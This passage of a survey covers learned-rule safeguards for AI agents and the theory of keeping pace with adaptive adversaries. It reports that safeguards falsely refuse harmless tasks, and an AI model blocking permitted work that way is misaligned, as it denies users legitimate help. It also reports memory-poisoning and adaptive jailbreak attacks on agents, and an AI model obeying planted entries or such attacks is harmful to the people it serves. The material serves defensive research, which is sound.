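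Choi and colleagues pair their rules with conditions for allowing a request, to limit such refusals. When they removed these conditions from Membrane's entries, the safeguard became stricter with both attackers and legitimate users. False refusals on AgentHarm rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, while attack success fell from 25.9% to 19.4%.

Le and colleagues tested for the same problem by giving harmless AgentHarm tasks to an agent with 14 rules learned from attacks. False refusals rose from zero to 5.1%, and the agent's score on the tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When the safeguard kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Some of these tasks have a legitimate purpose but include a step that looks harmful by itself. The judge marked them as harmful, and the safeguard wrote rules that blocked similar tasks, so a set of rules can become stricter even when nobody is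 attacking.

Hu and Hooi report that false refusals did not increase as their collection of rules grew. Their safeguard keeps at most four rules for each attack method and applies at most two to any request, so a larger collection does not place more restrictions on each user. They also found that accuracy on general knowledge and school math questions stayed within about two points, but this is weak evidence about false refusals because such questions rarely resemble attacks. Their system has no way to remove outdated rules or resolve conflicts between rules, and they leave open how well a large collection would work over a very long period.

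The rules' effectiveness also depends on which language model writes them. Ruan and colleagues tried several models in a test where attackers had tampered with the agent's stored memory. With rules written by GPT-5.5, attack success fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, and the agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks when there was no attack. But when the memory contained an attack, it completed only 7.2% of the user's legitimate tasks, down from 57.8% without learned rules. With rules written by GLM-5.2, it completed 85.9% of those tasks and let through fewer attacks. The agent was about equally useful with either set of rules when there was no attack, so testing usefulness only in that condition would have missed the difference.

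CAITLYN tests each new rule against known attacks and harmless examples before using it. But on one benchmark it blocked between 12.9% and 19.4% of harmless tasks, depending on the agent, while none of the other safeguards blocked more than 9.7%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's harmless conversations, which are built much like attacks. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 31 harmless tasks, so CAITLYN may have blocked only one to three more tasks per agent than the strictest alternative.

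### Planting false rules

A safeguard that learns from its users can also learn from users who want to mislead it. An attacker who cannot get money out of the bank's agent might still plant rules that make it refuse ordinary customers. Choi and colleagues tested Membrane with two kinds of false entry: harmless requests described as harmful, to cause refusals, and harmful requests described as harmless, to let attacks through. The table gives results on HarmBench with false entries added at a rate of 20%.

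| Attacker's access to the memory | False refusals when the aim is refusal | Attack success when the aim is harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Can influence only the feedback that Membrane learns from | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Can write entries directly | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Can write directly, but unchecked entries count for a tenth | 10.8% | 2.1% |

The false entries hardly helped harmful requests get through. Membrane treats its entries as background information and leaves the decision to the language model, which can still recognize a harmful request. It was much easier to cause refusals, and an attacker with direct access tripled them.

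Reducing the influence of unchecked entries solved the problem completely in this test, because Membrane never retrieved the false ones. However, a genuine rule about a new attack is also unchecked at first. Giving it only a tenth of its normal weight until someone reviews it will slow the safeguard's response and make the bank depend on labels again. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the instructions given to Membrane's language model, who might do better.

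CAITLYN's designers accept a similar delay, but to prevent misuse. By default, the system waits an hour between attempts to write new rules and makes at most ten attempts a day, so that an attacker cannot run up its costs with a flood of new attacks. If a user agrees to share new rules with other installations, human experts review them first. These limits also restrict how quickly the system can adapt to a real wave of attacks.

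### How long the attackers learn

None of the main tests of stored rules clearly gives the attacker as long to learn as the defender.

| Test | What the defender does | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, adaptive attacks | Adds rules throughout | Revises its prompts, with a fixed number of queries per behavior |
| Choi and colleagues, unfamiliar attacks | Adds rules throughout | Sends prompts prepared in advance |
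| Hu and Hooi, batches of attacks | Adds rules throughout | Sends prompts prepared in advance |
| Ruan and colleagues, adaptive attacks | Stops learning before the test | Revises its prompts against the finished rules |
| Liang and colleagues, new techniques | Repairs its rules once | Uses a prepared collection of attacks |

The attackers that Le and colleagues used come closest to adversaries that adapt. AutoDAN-Turbo is designed to build up strategies over many attempts, and it responds to the safeguard it faces. But it gets the same number of queries for the last behavior it tries to elicit as for the first, although the safeguard has by then learned from hundreds of episodes. A real attacker who found the safeguard harder to deceive could spend longer on it.

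Liang and colleagues tested CAITLYN through one round of repair. Its initial rules left agents vulnerable to a collection of new attack techniques. It then wrote new rules from the failures it had observed, and these substantially lowered attack success for three agents. To find out whether repair keeps pace with attackers who adapt, Liang and colleagues would have to let attackers study the new rules and respond, then repair the rules again, and repeat this many times.

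Some researchers train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment* (2025), for example, the attacker learns to find new strategies and the defender learns to resist them. In the first round, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against a model that had already undergone extra safety training. By the end, the defender had reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%. These methods change the models' weights, and Le and colleagues object that developers must retrain whenever the attacks or the underlying model change.

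That looks more like a win for the defender than a race in which neither side gains, but the 7% covers only one attacker, which may have run out of new attacks. This is local progress in Simione and Nolfi's terms, and only tests against attackers from outside the training could show whether it is also global. McFadden and colleagues' malware detectors lost most of their resistance once their attackers gained new ways to alter an app.

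All of these results come from benchmarks rather than real customers, although researchers at KakaoBank, a South Korean bank, helped develop Membrane, and researchers at the Chinese payments company Ant Group helped develop HARD. A company with a safeguard in daily use could run a frozen copy alongside the updated one for months and compare their decisions on the same requests. Those requests would come from attackers who can return as often as they like and tell others what worked.

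## What theory says about keeping pace with an adversary

How often a defender has to update depends on how quickly attackers find a way around each new rule. The following timing model is only an illustration. Suppose a bank replaces its fraud filter every T days, and fraudsters need τ days to find a way around each new version. If τ is less than T, they get past the filter for the rest of the interval, which is this share of the time:

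exposure = (T − τ)/T

If τ is T or more, exposure is zero. In the last column of the table, the bank also has to wait a week to learn which messages were fraudulent.

| Bank updates | τ = 5 days | τ = 1 day | τ = 5 days, labels a week late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 83% | 97% | 83% |
| Every 7 days | 29% | 86% | 64% |
| Every day | 0% | 0% | 58% |

Moving from monthly to weekly updates helps a great deal if fraudsters need five days to find a new trick. If they later need only one day, the bank is about as exposed with weekly updates as it used to be with monthly ones. Late labels limit the benefit of updating more often. If labels arrive a week late and fraudsters find a trick on day 5, the bank can identify it on day 12, and the weekly update closes it on day 14. Daily updates would close it only two days sooner.

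The model assumes that every update closes the latest trick completely and that fraudsters start from nothing each time. If they keep a spare trick ready, τ is zero and no schedule stops them. The model also treats τ as fixed. If fraudsters are equally likely to succeed at any moment and need five days on average, updating every three days leaves 25% exposure, because they sometimes succeed before the next update. The model leaves out false alarms, so it cannot show how many honest customers each update would block.

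### Regret and the Hedge method

The timing model does not explain how the bank should choose its next filter. Researchers in online learning, the study of algorithms that decide repeatedly and learn as they go, judge such choices by regret. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison strategy, usually the single rule that turned out best:

regret = Σ ℓₜ(rule used in round t) − the smallest Σ ℓₜ(k) for any one rule k

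where ℓₜ(k), between 0 and 1, is the loss that rule k would have had in round t.

A standard way to keep regret low is Hedge, also known as weighted majority. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, adapted it from an earlier rule by Littlestone and Warmuth. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out the steps:

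1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, multiply each rule's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a learning rate, and return to step 2.

Suppose the bank has 16 filters and plays 1,000 rounds. The best η is then about 0.149, so a filter loses 14% of its weight with each mistake. A filter with 20 more mistakes than another has only 5% of the other's weight, and Hedge rarely picks it.

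The method works because the total weight connects the learner's losses to those of the best rule. The total falls quickly when the learner does badly, but it can never fall below the weight of the best rule. The learner therefore can't lose much unless the best rule loses a lot too. For K rules and n rounds, this argument gives

expected regret ≤ ln K/η + ηn/8

The first term is large if the learner is slow to abandon bad rules, and the second is large if it reacts too strongly to each loss. With the best η they are equal, at about 18.6 each, so Hedge's expected number of losses is at most about 37 more than that of the best fixed filter. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the bound as √((n/2) ln K). A simpler analysis in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound twice as large.

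Over 100,000 rounds, the bound rises to about 372, or 0.4% of the rounds instead of 3.7%. Adding more filters makes little difference. Even 1,000 filters would raise the original bound only from 37 to 59. No algorithm can improve on the √(n ln K) growth rate in the worst case, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018).

### Why low regret can be little comfort

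The guarantee holds whatever the fraudsters do, even if they know every weight. But it only limits how many more mistakes the bank makes than its own best filter. If that filter makes 600 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, Hedge can make 637 and still meet the guarantee.

Ordinary regret also ignores how fraudsters would have reacted to a different filter. It compares filters on the messages they actually sent, which they wrote in response to the bank's real choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner could exploit this by repeating an action that makes the adversary punish every option equally. Its regret would stop growing because the alternatives would look just as bad, although it would have learned nothing about avoiding the punishment. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no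 natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead. It compares the learner's loss with what the learner would have lost by using another strategy from the start, with the adversary responding to that strategy. They prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary.

To prove this, suppose a learner picks option y first with probability p. The adversary responds only to that first choice. If it was y, the adversary gives every option a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise a loss of 0. If p is one half, the learner expects a total loss of about 500 over 1,000 rounds, while a learner that always used another option would have none. Ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round all options have the same loss.

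Real fraudsters do not retaliate forever, so the proof describes them poorly. But the bank's first filter could still have permanent consequences. If it reveals how the bank identifies customers, fraudsters can keep using that knowledge after the bank replaces the filter.

### Giving the adversary time to respond

Policy regret can be limited if the adversary responds only to the learner's last m actions. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each choice for a batch of more than m rounds, then treat the batch's average loss as a single result. The adversary's responses in the first m rounds still partly reflect the previous choice, but its later responses depend only on the current one. With a fixed number of options, policy regret over n rounds then grows no faster than n^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms.

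This conflicts with the timing model's advice. If fraudsters need five days to respond, weekly updates reduce exposure to 29%, but only the last two days of each week show how well the new filter works after they respond. A bank that judges filters by their first few days will choose those that do well before anyone has responded. It could test new filters for longer on a small share of customers, if fraudsters respond to that group's filter separately.

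Newer work allows more complicated strategies but still requires limits on the adversary. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) compare the learner with strategies that can change over time and react to earlier play. They show that regret can grow in proportion to time unless both sides' memories are limited and the comparison strategy does not change too much. One of their algorithms handles opponents who change their strategies slowly.

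They also show that ordinary regret can favor the wrong behavior. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In their version, players who minimize ordinary regret end up betraying each other and score 0.2 per round. Players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move score 0.6, although their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A bank has little reason to cooperate with fraudsters, but the example shows how much a learner can lose by ignoring how others respond to its behavior.

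*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which players cannot observe everything. It assumes the adversary's response is a fixed function of the learner's last m strategies. Like the theorems on repeated retraining, it therefore does not cover fraudsters who find new tricks against an old filter.

### When the best rule keeps changing

The best fixed rule is also too easy a benchmark for a learner when the best rule changes. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example that amounts to choosing a setting whose ideal value is 0 in the first half of the rounds and 1 in the second. If the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, the best fixed setting is 0.5, which loses 0.25 per round, or 250 over 1,000 rounds. A learner that switched from 0 to 1 halfway through would lose nothing.

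Dynamic regret uses this harder comparison, a strategy that picks the best rule in every round. To limit it, Besbes and colleagues put a budget on how much the losses can change:

V = the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any rule's expected loss

A single jump in a filter's miss rate from 0 to 100% uses a budget V of 1, and so do ten separate jumps of 10 percentage points. Besbes and colleagues prove that if V grows in proportion to time, any learner's worst-case dynamic regret does too. If V grows more slowly than time, a learner can bring its average regret toward zero.

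Their method restarts an ordinary learning algorithm every Δ rounds, so that old evidence does not mislead it. They prove that

dynamic regret ≤ (n/Δ) × ordinary regret over Δ rounds + 2ΔV

where n/Δ is rounded up. Short batches follow changes quickly but leave less time to learn. The table shows the result of putting Hedge's bound for 16 filters into this formula and choosing the best Δ.

| Rounds | Total change, V | Restart every | Dynamic regret at most | Per 100 rounds |
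|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 44 rounds | 270 | 27 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 953 rounds | 5,700 | 5.7 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 44 rounds | 26,600 | 27 |

In the second row, the same amount of change is spread over more rounds, so the average falls. In the third, change continues at its original pace, so a hundred times as much experience does not improve the guarantee. Fraudsters who produce an equally damaging new trick every week create this kind of change. Steady Red Queen dynamics are therefore the case where theory doesn't guarantee that the learner will catch up.

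The bank's defense may still be adequate when regret grows in proportion to time, because the regret per round can be small and the comparison is with someone who knows every attack in advance. In the timing model, fraudsters who need five days to adapt beat weekly updates 29% of the time indefinitely, which some banks could tolerate. Dynamic regret also assumes that the same attacks would have happened whatever the bank did, which is the weakness policy regret was meant to correct.

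More recent theory still limits change. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to losses that may have many local minima, as in neural networks, but it assumes that the average change per round shrinks toward zero, whether through rare large shifts or frequent small ones.

Privacy can make it even harder to keep up. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) studies learners that satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. A smaller value of the parameter ε sets a tighter limit. When the comparison strategy may switch rules S times in n rounds, an adaptive adversary can force dynamic regret to grow in proportion to n if ε is below roughly √(S/n). With ten switches in 1,000 rounds, this threshold is about 0.1. A bank with strict privacy rules may therefore be unable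 to react strongly enough to a few new frauds.

### Averages that settle while play keeps cycling

The defender's opponents may also use learning algorithms. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A bank plays a version of this game if its only investigator can watch either card payments or transfers and a fraudster chooses one of the two. At equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability, and the bank catches half the frauds.

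Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, showed that when both players use methods from the same family as Hedge, their choices averaged over time approach the equilibrium, but their actual choices never settle. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again.

For Hedge, the cycle in this example follows a simple equation. Let x be the probability that the bank watches card payments and y the probability that the fraudster uses them. In a version where both sides adjust continuously,

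x(1 − x) × y(1 − y)

never changes. If the bank starts at 80% and the fraudster at 50%, the product is 0.04. Both probabilities then swing between 20% and 80% indefinitely, and the share of frauds caught swings between 40% and 60%. Someone who looked only at the yearly average would see both sides at 50% and might think that they had reached equilibrium.

Low regret does not rule out this cycling, because both players' average regret shrinks toward zero as they cycle. The same equations describe how the shares of types change in evolving populations, so the hosts and parasites in the earlier model cycled for much the same reason. Their swings grew because the populations changed in separate generations, whereas the theorem covers continuous adjustment.

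It also requires an equilibrium in which both sides use all their options. If the only equilibrium paired one filter with one attack, play could settle there. The interests of a bank and a fraudster also aren't exactly opposed, because false alarms harm the bank without benefiting the fraudster.

Cycling makes the defender predictable. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) notes that approximately repeating behavior becomes easier to predict over time. A fraudster who recognized the pattern could use card payments just as the bank turned to transfers. The bank can avoid this by using its long-run average as its strategy, which means choosing between the two at random with equal probability every time, but this works only while the game stays the same.

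Other methods are meant to damp the cycle. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, score each new strategy against current opponents and against a "marker", an older strategy that changes only when the evidence for a replacement is strong enough. In rock-paper-scissors, the ordinary search's distance from equilibrium rose slightly, from 0.079 to 0.088. With the marker, the distance fell to 0.0005. Shi and colleagues claim their method is the most precise overall, but in their results a method that adjusts for the opponent's likely next move came closer to equilibrium in this game, and another method came closer in a version with 1,000 strategies.

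Learners can also do better if everyone uses a suitable algorithm. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) presents a method that keeps regret below a constant, however long the game, when all players use it. Fraudsters have no reason to use it, but the method also has a guarantee against arbitrary opponents, which grows with √n. Its constants are so large that, with two players and 16 options, the bound for 1,000 rounds is about 2,100, more than the learner could possibly lose. The result therefore matters mainly for long games, and it concerns ordinary regret, not policy regret.

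### How a defender who only reacts can do well

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who waits for attacks is not always bound to lose. Their defender divides a fixed budget among the steps an attacker could take through a computer system. Money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use.

In one of their examples, a web server leads to a valuable database. If the defender spends half the budget on each, the attacker earns back only what he spends. If the defender spends it all on the server, the attacker can earn five times what he spends by continuing to the database. If the defender spends it all on the database, the attacker can attack the server for free.

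The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system. After each attack, it uses a rule much like Hedge to move some of its budget toward the steps the attacker used. Barth and colleagues compare it with the best fixed allocation, chosen with knowledge of the whole system. For 16 equally exposed steps and 1,000 attacks, their bound implies that the attacker's average profit is higher by at most about 4% of the defender's budget than it would be against that fixed allocation.

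Like ordinary regret, this comparison uses the attacks that actually happened, although the attacker might have behaved differently against the fixed allocation. That matters less here because a good fixed allocation limits the attacker's profit whichever attack he chooses. The reactive defender's average result is therefore still close to that limit.

How much the bank loses depends heavily on how its investigator reacts to past fraud. Suppose an uncaught fraud brings in $100 by card and $50 by transfer. If the investigator always watches the channel used last time, the fraudster can alternate between the two and average $75 per round. If the investigator chooses at random each round, watching cards two thirds of the time and transfers the rest, the fraudster averages about $33 whatever he does. A bank that used Hedge for 1,000 rounds would expect to lose at most about $35 per round without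 knowing the best mix in advance, provided it learned after each round which channel he had used. Barth and colleagues accordingly advise defenders to consider all past attacks, giving older ones less weight, and not to overreact to the latest.

A reactive defender can do better than a proactive one who misjudges the attacker. Suppose only one of 16 equally exposed targets is valuable. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one has to divide his budget equally among them, and the attacker's return is 16 times what it would have been if the defender had known. A reactive defender learns which target is valuable by watching the attacks.

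The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- No single attack is catastrophic. This suits spam better than an agent with authority to transfer a company's savings, because the defender has to survive long enough to learn.
- The defender can move its budget freely. Rewriting a stored rule is easy, but retraining staff takes time.
- The defender sees the attacks. Malware that fools every antivirus product teaches a detector nothing.
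- Extra spending always makes an attack proportionally more expensive. Barth and colleagues say this describes a manager's budget, not a race to fix individual bugs. A spammer who rewords a message can make a word rule useless at once.

The benchmark also weakens if attackers keep opening new routes. The best fixed defense then has to spread the same budget over more of them, so matching it becomes a weaker guarantee. Barth and colleagues can extend the comparison to a defender who revises his allocation a fixed number of times, but this helps only if changes are rare.

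A further result compares the attacker's return on spending under the reactive defense and the best fixed defense, but its guarantee takes longer to become useful. With 16 steps and a single entry point of standard exposure, the formula requires about 940 attacks to ensure that the return is at most twice what it would be under the best fixed defense. Getting within 10% requires about 28,000. These are worst-case figures, and a reactive defender may do well much sooner.

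### Committing to a rule while expecting the response

A defender can also try to choose a rule that will still work after attackers respond. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and chooses his best response. If r(w) is the attacker's best response to rule w, the defender chooses the w that minimizes

loss(w, r(w))

Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter and the robust scoring rule in Nairobi both anticipate a response in this way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes a general version, which Brückner and Scheffer introduced in 2011 as Stackelberg prediction games. The attacker knows the defender's model, and the defender knows the attacker's costs and every action the attacker can take. In a related version, the attacker and defender move at the same time.

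The bank's decision to watch cards two thirds of the time is a Stackelberg strategy. It works even if the fraudster knows the probabilities, as long as he cannot tell where the investigator will be on a given day. But the bank has to know how much the fraudster gains from each channel. If it thought both were worth the same to him, it would watch each half the time, and he would make $50 per attempt from cards instead of $33.

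Tests of these models can rely on favorable assumptions. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) compares an ordinary regression model with one that anticipates an adversary who alters data about wine. The second model assumes that both sides know the adversary's costs, so the comparison shows how much anticipation helps under ideal conditions.

More accurate predictions do not necessarily produce better strategies. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) gives the example of a ranger who predicts where elephants are and plans patrols accordingly, while poachers know the true locations and respond to the patrols. It argues for training a prediction model on how well the resulting strategy performs after the opponent responds. In the bank's case, estimates of $200 and $100 would be badly wrong but still produce the ideal mix, because only the ratio matters. Estimates of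 $120 and $70 would be closer to the truth but produce a worse mix, from which the fraudster could make $37.

An attacker can deceive a defender who learns his preferences by watching him. Suppose the fraudster behaves during a trial period as if transfers were worth $100 and cards $50. The bank would then watch cards only a third of the time, and he could average $67 from them. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can always compute false preferences that are at least nearly optimal for him, in several models of how the leader learns. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) finds that he can learn to do this efficiently without first knowing the leader's payoffs, so keeping them secret does not reliably protect the leader.

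The fraudster must give up real gains while he deceives the defender. Deception also requires coordination, and a fraudster who competes with hundreds of others may prefer to take the money now. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) proposes exact and approximate methods that defenders can use to reduce the loss from an untruthful attacker.

### Who leads depends on who updates faster

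Stackelberg models usually make the defender the leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays unchanged for months, spammers respond to it, so its owner leads. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the filter soon adapts to each new message. Spammers then do best by choosing the message that will work best after the filter retrains, so they lead.

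The defender can benefit from following. Zrnic and colleagues study logistic regression, a common classification method, when people can change their features but not their correct labels. In this setting, both sides do better when the people lead and the classifier follows. In the investigator example, the order makes no difference if both sides can randomize, because their interests are exactly opposed.

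Those results require one side to update much more often than the other, and the defender to know how fast its opponents adapt. They also assume that people learn with low regret and that each side has a single best response. Real fraudsters adapt at different speeds, so a filter that retrains daily could lead against the fastest and follow the slowest.

Fast updating can also let others control the system. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the shortage, and returned when fares had risen. Fraudsters could similarly send harmless messages that resemble a coming attack, so that a quickly retrained filter learns to let similar messages through. In the timing model, a shorter update interval can never hurt because the fraudsters only respond to the current filter and never try to influence the next one.
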